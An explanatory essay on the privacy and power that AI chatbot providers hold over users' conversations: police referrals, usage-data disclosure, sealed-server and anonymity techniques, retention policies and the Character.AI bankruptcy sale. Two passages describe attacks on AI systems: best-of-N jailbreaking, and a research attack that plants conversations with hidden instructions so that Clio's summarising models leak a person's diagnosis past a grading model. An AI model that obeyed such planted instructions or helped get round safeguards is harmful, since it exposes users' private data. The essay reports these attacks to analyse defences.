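The company may not have to do anything. An official who remembers what he once told a chatbot might be gentler with its maker than he would otherwise be. There is no direct evidence of this, although surveillance by governments has had a similar effect. After Edward Snowden revealed how much the US government was monitoring, people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects and made fewer searches that they thought might attract attention, according to studies cited by Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*

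### The decision to call the police

Providers do openly expose users in one way, by reporting conversations to the authorities without being asked. They usually have good reasons for these proactive referrals.

In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary, according to Cybernews.

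OpenAI had made the opposite choice in June 2025, when it suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Its staff had found no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reporting users more readily might prevent some attacks, but it would also send police after more people who were only venting.

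Cheon and colleagues examined when a referral is justified and whether companies disclose how they decide. They drew up eight criteria, mostly from American rules on when therapists, doctors and email providers may break confidentiality. To be justified, a referral must meet the required criteria, and also the presumptive ones unless a narrow exception published in advance applies. In October 2026 they collected the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and three of the researchers judged 27 documents against the criteria.

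| Criterion | Strength | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| The target is identifiable | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A human decides from facts in the conversation, and the deciding factors are public | Required | Only OpenAI commits to human review; none publishes the deciding factors |
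| The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm doesn't go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
| The company hands over only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit on the amount |
| Courts separately control punishment for the conversation itself | Recommended, for the state | Outside the assessment of companies |
| Users know the procedure in advance and learn of a referral afterward | Required in advance, recommended afterward | OpenAI describes its procedure; none promises to tell users afterward |

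No company disclosed its specific thresholds for referring a worrying conversation to the police. Even OpenAI's good results depend on which of its documents governs. Its safety notice limits referral to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but its privacy policy also allows it to share data with governments to protect its own rights or property. If the privacy policy governs, no company limits referral to threats to life. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to property as well as to people.

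The three evaluators agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, so their readings are fairly consistent, although all three used the same guidelines. They examined only public documents. The companies may well have stricter internal rules, but users have no way of knowing.

This discretion is power even when a company uses it well, because the company chooses between two kinds of mistake on everyone's behalf. Imagine that 10,000 users a year write about killing someone, and five of them will try. If the provider refers them all to the police, 9,995 people who would have done nothing are investigated. If it refers only the 200 who mention a target, a method and a date, and two of the five are among them, it spares 9,797 harmless people an investigation but misses three attackers. Reasonable people could defend either threshold. Legislatures and courts set the rules for therapists who face this choice,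 whereas US law permits companies to disclose in an emergency but doesn't require it.

OpenAI has already lowered its threshold for reporting users. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, it told the Canadian government that it could now refer users who had not explicitly stated a target, means or timing. None of the documents Cheon and colleagues analyzed sets different criteria for different countries, so a change described in a letter to one government may have affected users everywhere. The change may have been the right one, but the philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does. Users are in roughly that position while the company doesn't publish its rules for reporting them and can change those rules alone.

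Referral could also serve a company's political interests. The clauses about protecting property are broad enough that a provider might report people planning to block the entrance to one of its data centers. No such case has come to light. Under the narrower rule Cheon and colleagues propose, the company could report them only if someone's life or physical safety was in serious danger.

### Who decides what the public knows about AI use

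Lawmakers need to know how people use AI, but the companies they would regulate hold most of the records. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) called this a "use case information gap" and warned that policymakers can't investigate harms they don't know about.

The companies have since published a good deal. OpenAI created a data initiative called Signals, partly to inform economic policy, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced its first country-by-country figures in August. Google based a July report on 15 million conversations, according to *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026). These publications are more useful than none, but each company chose what to count.

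Accurate figures can leave different impressions depending on which ones a provider publishes. In January 2026 Anthropic classed 52% of sampled Claude.ai conversations as augmentation, in which people work with the model, and 45% as automation, in which they hand a task over. Automation dominated among requests through its API. A minister who saw only the Claude.ai figures would worry less about jobs than one who saw only the API result. Anthropic published both, but it could have left one out without anybody noticing.

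In August 2026, a project called the AI Observatory tried to provide an independent check on the companies' data. Its researchers, led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had consented to share. The combined set covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that Reuel said of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

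The team applied the method Anthropic had used to select conversations about work. According to MINT Research's account of Guo's article, this method would have removed 48% of the collection as non-work. Health and relationships came up in 44.2% of the removed conversations, compared with 31.2% in Anthropic's analysis. Sexual content came up in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%, and harassment and hate in 27.5%, compared with 5.66%. A legislature might want to regulate chatbots on these subjects.

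Anthropic disclosed the filter when it launched its economic index. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's societal impacts team, said it kept only conversations "actually about work". The filter makes sense for studying the economy, and the January 2026 edition also counts personal and educational use. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow specific research questions and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond.

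The 48% also doesn't measure how much Anthropic left out of its own data, because the Observatory's collection includes other companies' chatbots and, as Anthropic points out, public datasets tend to overrepresent casual use. The finding is better evidence of a general problem, which is that readers who mistake a report on AI use at work for one on AI use in general will miss the subjects most sensitive for the companies.

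Other company reports have similar gaps. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT left out users under 18 and banned accounts, as The Decoder noted, so it is little help to people writing rules for children or studying serious misuse. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) observes that recent company reports don't mention erotic conversations, though the reports may have counted them under a broader heading. A company can have an innocent reason for each of these choices, such as protecting children's privacy, but together the choices can still make the company look good.

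Independent researchers have fewer conversations to study than AI companies do. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists studies by Anthropic and OpenAI of about a million conversations each, and one by Microsoft of 200,000. Google's sample is about 600 times the size of the Observatory's. People who donate their chats may also hold back the embarrassing ones, so the Observatory could itself underestimate sensitive use.

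But that disadvantage is shrinking. The Rutgers collection is larger than either of those million-conversation samples. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans who were paid to share their ChatGPT and Gemini histories. If a company published a seriously misleading account of how people use its chatbot, data from panels like these would have a good chance of contradicting it. The panels are less useful for studying business use, because people are rarely free to share their chat histories from work.

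Anthropic has also let outsiders study its data in a pilot. In describing the pilot, the company acknowledged that usage data is "concentrated in a handful of labs" (Anthropic, 2026). Its contracts with the three research teams let it review their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and anything that could help with misuse, but not block a finding because it was inconvenient. The company says it withheld or altered only categories showing how users got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of each study. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford team's paper, describes the removed conversations more broadly, as ones that broke Anthropic's usage policies. The difference is small, but the researchers couldn't check which description was accurate because they never saw the conversations.

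The policy writer Anton Leicht has proposed requiring AI developers to give statistical agencies detailed usage data, according to MINT Research. Under such a law, companies would no longer choose whether to share it. An agency could then produce figures on AI use much as it does on employment, but the state would also hold more of the data.

### When the state holds the leverage

A government that can compel a provider to hand over data could gain most of this leverage, even if the provider is unwilling. For example, OpenAI's servers are in the United States, so American authorities might be able to obtain a record of what Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, was considering when he used ChatGPT. French authorities might also be able to obtain his conversations with LeChat. Germany's guidelines on AI in government already refer to reducing reliance on American companies.

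A state can also do more with a critic's secret than a provider can, since it can arrest him rather than just embarrass him. A provider risks losing customers if it misuses what it learns, while a government investigating its opponents may have little to fear from them. A government could also ask a provider for the names of people who had sought advice on organizing a protest, much as US police have obtained records from Google of people who searched for a particular address.

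Providers sometimes impede government access to users' data. US law enforcement generally needs a warrant to read private messages such as email, though Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the statute that protects those messages also covers chatbots. Five of the six companies they studied have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data, with some exceptions. But Cheon and colleagues also cite research showing that technology companies have at times cooperated with surveillance informally, without full legal process. A provider that wanted a government contract or a lenient regulator might offer such help, which would give both sides leverage and a reason to keep the arrangement quiet.

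### How much the lack of a known case proves

Providers openly use aggregated logs in politics when they publish figures for policymakers. None of the studies and reports discussed here documents a provider secretly using conversation logs for political gain. This is reassuring only to the extent that secret use would be likely to become public.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider has misused its logs. Hearing of no misuse should lower that estimate to about 17% if misuse would become public 80% of the time, but only to about 47% if it would become public 10% of the time.

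Blackmail is probably close to the first case, because any victim could report it. Misleading figures are becoming easier to catch as independent collections grow. Reading a minister's drafts to prepare for a meeting is closer to the second case, because the minister wouldn't know and the lobbying that followed would look normal.

Most of what the public knows about misuse at older companies came from people inside them. Employees told reporters how Amazon used its sellers' data, and leaked material exposed ByteDance's plan. Employees at an AI provider could also expose misuse, and many of them care deeply about how their company behaves. But looking up sellers or tracking journalists took a team, all of whom knew about it. With software like Clio, one person could ask what officials in a particular ministry are worried about and get an answer without any colleague reading the conversations.

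## Technical limits on what a provider can learn

That search would fail if the company couldn't read the officials' conversations, couldn't tell whose they were, or hadn't kept them. Confidential computing runs a model in sealed hardware so that the operator can't read the conversation. Running a model on one's own computer also keeps the content from the provider. With unlinkable access, the provider can read a request but can't tell who sent it. With zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the conversation. Differential privacy limits only how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person, and the provider still keeps the conversations and the accounts attached to them.

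### How a phone checks a sealed server

A messaging app can encrypt a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. This doesn't work for a chatbot, because the model needs the plain text to write an answer. Confidential computing keeps the plain text on a server whose hardware prevents anyone else from reading it, including the company that owns the server. The user's device has to check that the server has this protection before sending anything.

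Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company does this for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Suppose the woman with the resignation letter asks her phone to revise it:

1. The phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs. The relay removes the phone's internet address.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work among servers, offers a few that are probably free. It has no information about whose phone is asking, so it can't steer her to a particular machine.
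3. Each server presents a certificate for its encryption keys and a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. Engineers call this proof attestation.
4. The phone looks for the fingerprint in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without leaving a trace. If the fingerprint is missing, the phone sends nothing.
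5. The phone encrypts the letter so that only the servers that passed the check can read it.
6. A server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes her data.

The phone also attaches a single-use credential to show that it is entitled to the service. Apple issues these credentials with a blind signature, which means it signs each one without seeing it. When a credential comes back, Apple can recognize its own signature but can't tell which phone the credential belongs to.

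Apple can still see which model the phone requested, a little context needed for routing, and a fixed set of measurements about how the servers are running. Its staff can't log in to the servers remotely, even during a breakdown. Outsiders can download the software and compare it with the log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish each version. A phone may therefore send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. If Apple released a version that spied on users, the log would preserve evidence of it, but researchers might not find it until the version had been in use for weeks.

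The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. A dishonest Apple could certify a server that wasn't sealed. Apple says an outside observer monitors how it prepares the servers. In 2026 it also began running some requests in Google's data centers, on Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent vendors there vouch for any component that could leak data, which partly answers the objection. Apple still decides which software its phones will trust, and when it announced the change, it said the full protections would arrive gradually.

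### What auditors found in Meta's version

Meta launched Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on May 13, 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "not even Meta" can read the conversations, and says that other companies can still see the questions and answers in their own incognito modes. That is true of ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI can keep for 30 days.

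Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system Meta first built to summarize WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a process much like Apple's, with an anonymous credential, a relay, and a check against a public log. But Meta depends more on other companies than Apple does. AMD makes the processors and signs their certificates, and according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Fastly runs the relay and Cloudflare keeps the log.

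For the summarization service, Cloudflare's log also includes fingerprints of the prompts Meta gives the model. If Meta does the same for Incognito Chat, a new fingerprint would appear if it told the model to discourage people from quitting their jobs. Outsiders would know that the instructions had changed, though the fingerprint alone wouldn't show how.

Meta paid for two outside reviews before launching the summarization service. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the second, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One was that the servers loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint. A Meta insider could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the fingerprint.

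Another serious problem was that the proof did not show when a server had made it. Someone who broke into one server once could have saved its proof and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received users' messages indefinitely. Meta fixed this by tying each proof to a random number from the user's connection. It also restricted the settings. Before launch, it fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed, with an explanation for each.

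Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes the less serious finding that changing encryption keys could expose users' identities. A company that gives one person a key nobody else has can recognize that person's requests by the key, even without a name or address.

The audit is good evidence that the basic design works and that a provider's small mistakes can break it. It took place about nine months before Incognito Chat appeared, so it covers the underlying system but not the chat feature. The hardware doesn't fully protect against someone who can physically tamper with a server. Researchers also still have trouble rebuilding Meta's published software exactly, which they would need to do to be sure what is in it. Meta can still see reliability logs, such as error messages, that it allows out of the sealed servers.

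In return for this privacy, users give up the assistant's memory of past conversations. An Incognito session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. If the woman discussed her doubts on Wednesday, she would have to explain them again on Friday. Apple's system also limits how much of a user's history the company can use to personalize answers, as Axios noted. Apple's system doesn't cover requests that users choose to send to ChatGPT.

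### Running the model at home

When people run an open-weight model on their own machine, the model's maker receives nothing, and they can disconnect the machine from the internet to make sure. They therefore don't have to trust a sealed server. Apple itself treats processing on the device as the safer choice and uses its cloud only for what the device can't handle.

The main drawback is lower quality, because the model has to fit in the machine's memory. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 15 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, which fits on a good laptop. At the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several expensive chips. A law firm could buy that server, but the woman probably couldn't.

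### Hiding who is asking

Unlinkable access lets people use the best models without telling the provider who they are. The provider then resembles Archive, the imaginary company that holds every conversation but can't tell which ones came from the same person. Payment makes this difficult, because a credit card or subscription normally identifies the customer.

Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution based on a form of blind signature, similar to Apple's credentials. It lets the provider check that someone has paid for a request without learning who. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a user who deposits $100 in digital currency and sends 500 questions to a model. The provider receives 500 valid payments but can't connect them to the depositor or to each other.

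Bills can still reveal something, because charges based on the exact length of an answer differ between requests. A reply to the proposal suggested grouping requests into a few size classes and charging the same price for every request in a class. Users would pay for capacity they didn't need, adding 20 to 40% to the cost by the reply's estimate.

The relay is another weak point, because a company that forwards people's questions might read them. The creators of the Open Anonymity Project, which offers unlinkable access, said on a podcast from the browser company Brave that the relay must not see the questions or answers. Many commercial services ask users to trust that the relay does not see them.

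The provider, however, sees all the text, and text can identify its author. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how often it does. They treated the older three quarters of a set of real conversations as a provider's records of known customers, and removed the identities from the newest quarter. They then tried to match each of the newest conversations to a customer by using embeddings to find the old conversation closest to it in meaning.

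Researchers correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of programmers using coding assistants who had a history, and for up to about 10% of general chatbot users who had one. In both cases, they set the threshold to wrongly match no more than 10% of people without a history. The result for programmers comes from only about 30 people, who may be easy to recognize because they return to the same projects.

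The provider would make a lot of mistakes in identifying general users. Suppose 1,000 people use an anonymous service, and the provider has old records on half of them. It would correctly identify about 50 of the 500 people in its records and wrongly identify about 50 of the others. An advertiser could tolerate that error rate, but a company trying to find out which official had drafted a bill could easily accuse the wrong one.

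Pham and colleagues tried software that changes a writer's style and software that replaces names with placeholders. Neither helped much, because people can be identified by what they write about as well as how they write. A single recognizable conversation is enough to identify someone, so a defense has to disguise every conversation. The woman's letter names her employer and her manager, and if she removes the names, the model can't check that she has spelled them correctly.

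### Fable 5 and zero data retention

In August 2026, Dinneen and Vagle wrote that organizations with zero data retention could not use Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic's documents confirm this. Since June 9, 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept what businesses send to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. If an organization has retention switched off, its requests to these models fail with an error, according to *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Organizations could keep zero data retention for Anthropic's older models.

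The company says it needs the logs to catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If the provider doesn't keep earlier requests, each attempt looks like an isolated failure. Attackers can spread espionage and extortion campaigns over even more requests and accounts.

As of late November, the rule still applied by default, but with an exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible business customers will be able to choose zero data retention with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their own internal applications. The exception is temporary, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. It doesn't cover the more restricted Mythos models.

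The permanent replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in stages starting in the fall. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of misuse and sends its warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, except that OpenAI also receives each warning's category and severity.

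There is reason to take Anthropic's explanation for the June rule seriously, though some customers suspected a commercial motive. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* quotes an August report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could cost it business if rivals didn't follow. Some businesses did decline to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which didn't want to expose its private test questions. The replacement suggests that Anthropic needed to search across requests but didn't need to hold the logs itself.

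Zero data retention also has gaps unrelated to Fable. It doesn't cover Anthropic features that have to store data to work, such as file storage and long-running agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that OpenAI has never applied it to ChatGPT's consumer plans. The woman therefore couldn't get it on her personal account.

Even when a provider deletes users' text, its software could first add to a running count of questions about layoffs. A contract might forbid this, but the technology doesn't prevent it. The two new safety systems also depend on software that reads stored text, and by August neither company had explained in detail how its software would read that text or published an independent audit.

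The clearest benefit of zero data retention is that nobody can later demand or steal data the provider doesn't have. When a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, the company said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected. It is less clear whether a court could obtain logs that a provider's software searches on a customer's own servers.

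### What differential privacy hides

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. A method of publishing statistics is differentially private if removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. Smaller values of ε give more protection.

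If ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the woman's data as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her data was included could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

Suppose 100,000 users discussed leaving a job last month, and each adds at most one to the count. The usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. For a count like this, the standard deviation of the noise is:

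√2 ÷ ε = √2 ÷ 1 ≈ 1.4

The provider might publish 100,001 or 99,998. The noise would exceed 10 only about once in 22,000 times, so the published count would be very close to the true one. If only three people had discussed leaving a particular firm, noise of the same size would be nearly half the true figure, so readers couldn't rely on the published count.

The provider could also still detect trends. In the earlier example, conversations about leaving a job rose from 1,000 in September to 1,200 in October, with a standard error of 46.90. Adding this noise to both counts would raise the standard error to 46.95. To protect people who had up to 20 such conversations a month, the provider would need 20 times as much noise, which would raise the standard error to about 62. The increase of 200 would still be more than three standard errors.

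Google has used this kind of protection on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) studies what people ask Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to do. Google's researchers weren't allowed to look at the images, which often show users or their families, so they used Urania, the system by Liu and colleagues, to find overall trends. Urania groups similar conversations and describes each group using only keywords that many of its conversations share. It also asks multiple-choice questions about each conversation and adds up the answers. Both stages use differential privacy.

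Like Clio's anonymous summaries, differential privacy protects individuals but leaves population patterns available to the provider. The provider adds noise only to what it publishes, so it still has the exact numbers and the original conversations.

### When a summary gives someone away

Annamalai and colleagues recovered private facts from a local copy of Clio by planting conversations. Suppose an attacker knows a neighbor's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn his diagnosis. If Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble the conversation the neighbor probably had. If the neighbor's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio keeps it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to mention the disease in the summary.

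Clio's final privacy check, a grading model, didn't catch this. When Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, it flagged none and gave more than half the best possible grade. The model's stated rationale was that an age, a sex and a common illness identify nobody, which is true unless the reader already has a particular person in mind.

When the researchers tried the attack on Urania with ε set at 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attack extracted were correct, depending on which models ran the system, compared with 100% for Clio. This is much stronger protection than the formal guarantee, which at that setting allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 72 billion. With ε at 50, the attack was right every time on one set of models. Urania also missed more topics than Clio. It protects each conversation separately,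 so someone who has many conversations about the same illness gets less protection.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described some countermeasures. Privacy specialists later failed to identify anyone from its published summaries, but they weren't asked to consider an attacker who plants conversations. An attacker would probably have to plant a very large number of conversations in the real system, because Clio samples from all of Claude's traffic. One of the three researchers behind the attack works at Google, whose researchers also developed Urania.

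This kind of leak matters a great deal to the neighbor, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's power, because Anthropic already had his conversation.

### What each method does to each power

The table assumes that every method works as intended.

| Method | Persuasion | Advertising | Competition | Political leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | No profile and no lessons from past chats, but the provider's model still answers | Hard to target, unless the provider seals its advertising software in with the model | Hides a customer's methods; bills may still show demand | Hides officials' drafts and voters' doubts |
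| Open-weight model run locally | The maker can't change the model after the download | None | None, and nobody can cut off access | None from conversations |
| Unlinkable access | No profile unless the text identifies the user; lessons from other people remain | Can still match the current conversation | Methods stay visible, but not whose they are | Individuals are harder to find; voters' doubts stay visible |
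| Zero data retention | No stored profile, but the provider's model still answers | Not offered on the ChatGPT plans that carry advertisements | No stored text to study later; bills still show demand | No old drafts to search or hand over |
| Differential privacy | No limit | No limit | Hides single customers in published totals | Protects individuals in published figures; voters' doubts stay visible |

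Persuasion is the hardest power to limit, because most of these methods remove personal information but still let the model converse with the user. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation added far more to persuasiveness than personal information did. A local model helps more, because its maker can't adjust it to suit a new purpose, though it still has any bias from its training.

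Sealed servers limit advertising and leverage over individuals much more, because both depend more on reading what people write. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* notes that the feature makes personalized advertising harder and considers the tradeoff worthwhile. Meta has limited the effect on its advertising by making the feature optional, so it can still use most ordinary conversations with Meta AI to choose advertisements.

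If a provider applies differential privacy to each employee of a business customer, the combined data from a large firm's 5,000 employees can still reveal a clear pattern about the firm. The firm itself is protected only if the provider treats all of its data as a single contribution and adds enough noise to hide it.

### The case for letting providers see something

Hiding users' conversations from a provider also hides attackers' conversations. Anthropic could not have found the network of coordinated accounts that Clio exposed if it had been unable to read requests, link them to each other or keep records of them. The company also says that monitoring can reveal when someone has stolen a business customer's login. Meta's staff could not review an Incognito Chat in which someone planned a shooting, so they could not make a proactive referral, though the model could still refuse to help.

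One compromise is to run the safety software inside the sealed system and let only its warnings out. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk summary, Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer working on such systems, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine access by staff. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because a company that has never seen a conversation can't tell whether its software misjudged it. Under OpenAI's plan, a business contesting a warning can choose to share the relevant text, but it gives up some privacy by doing so.

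What a provider can learn from warnings also depends on their categories. A system limited to 20 kinds of warning at five levels of severity can send only 100 different messages, so it could never pass on a minister's draft. But if one category were "political organizing", the warnings alone would be enough to find activists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its exact criteria by August, and outsiders can't check for such a category unless the company makes the software available for inspection, as Apple does.

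The safety argument is also stronger for some models and users than for others. It is persuasive for a model that can help someone break into a bank's network, and the companies designed their new systems mainly to address such attacks. It is a much weaker reason for a provider to keep a resignation letter. Anthropic considers 30 days long enough to look for misuse by businesses of its most capable models, but it keeps consumers' conversations for five years if they allow training.

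## Company promises, contracts and law

Most people who use a chatbot have none of these technical protections. The provider's own policies, its contracts and the law determine what it may do with their conversations. These rules can limit what a provider collects, the individual profiles it builds, the population patterns it finds, and how it uses those profiles and patterns. Most existing rules deal with collection and profiles, but a company can time a political campaign or choose which market to enter using population patterns alone.

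### What six privacy policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 documents that governed the chatbots of six American companies in May 2025, and takes into account Anthropic's later change to its training default.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Trains on data from its other products |
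|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not specified | Some indefinitely | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opt out | Not specified |
| Google | Yes | The study gives conflicting answers | 18 months by default; 3 years if a person has reviewed them | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | None clearly stated | Some indefinitely | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely | Yes |
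| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Some indefinitely | No |

The entry for Amazon is based on a notice in its Nova chatbot, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training. Microsoft's policy covered data from Bing, MSN and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta's covered posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. Only Microsoft described removing certain personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats.

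The details were hard to find. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents. Most companies email customers about major changes to the main policy but not the secondary ones. King and colleagues also describe a two-tier system, in which organizations get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it.

The policies gave the companies the most freedom to study patterns across users. OpenAI's policy allowed it to aggregate or de-identify personal data and use the result to study how people use its services, add features and do research. Anthropic's allowed similar processing to "study user behavior". These purposes could cover almost any product decision, and neither clause excluded data from users who had opted out of training.

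Since May 2025 the companies have mostly given themselves more freedom to use people's data. Meta and OpenAI have introduced new uses of data for advertising, and Google has begun training on Search uploads. Meta's change covers some conversations that people have through its smart glasses, according to Axios. Claude has also gained a memory. Meta's Incognito Chat is an important change in the other direction. Axios argues that whether a company trains on prompts now matters less than whether the prompts shape its system's understanding of the user, and what the company can do with that understanding.

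In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken privacy promise as deception. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises while they are in force, but also to promise little.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A new owner may not keep the old owner's promises. Character.AI let people talk with invented characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell its business, including its users' conversations.

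In November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the chats would come with IP addresses and, for users the company had flagged, risk scores. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The states said the deal would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honor requests to delete data.

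Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose policy forbids transferring personal data can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court, after hearing from a privacy ombudsman, finds that the sale breaks no other law. Many companies avoid this restriction by reserving the right to transfer data along with the business. OpenAI's privacy policy has long included such a clause, and it mentions bankruptcy.

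On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. He approved the auction rules on November 4, and the next day the company filed a standard contract for bidders. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract contained none of the nine conditions that the states had set for any buyer. On November 18, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed Lucy Thomson as the ombudsman the states had wanted. She can only make recommendations to the court.

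The judge also made Character.AI name the investor behind its opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day when the company chose it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the investor was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive the brand, website, apps, AI models, and users' accounts and chat histories, so that the service can continue. It will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. As of December 5, the court had not approved either deal and was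 due to consider both on December 7 and 8.

The company says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the platform. That distinction is fair, but it rests on the buyer's plan, while adult users' protection depends on what the court's order requires. The exclusion of minors works only where the company has their ages right, so the files may still include data from a 15-year-old who registered as 20.

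The models are going to the buyer too. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. The FTC dealt with this problem in 2022, when it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data it had improperly collected from children. The states asked Shannon to exclude models trained on sensitive data, but the company's announcement mentions no such exclusion.

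The price is a rough guide to what intimate chat histories are worth to a buyer. Divided among the roughly 19 million US accounts not registered to minors, the $32 million comes to about $1.70 an account, and that also covers the brand, the software and users abroad. A bankrupt company facing investigations by many states can't expect a good price, but even allowing for that, bidders didn't value the histories highly. A provider that could combine them with an advertising business might value them more.

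### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper suspected that people were using ChatGPT to get around its paywall, and that the evidence disappeared whenever they deleted their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

The order applied to consumer accounts, including temporary chats, and to most developers' traffic, but not to the Enterprise and Edu plans or to customers with zero data retention. When a user covered by the order deleted a conversation that summer, it disappeared from her history, but OpenAI kept a copy. One user asked to join the case to defend his privacy, and Wang refused. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June.

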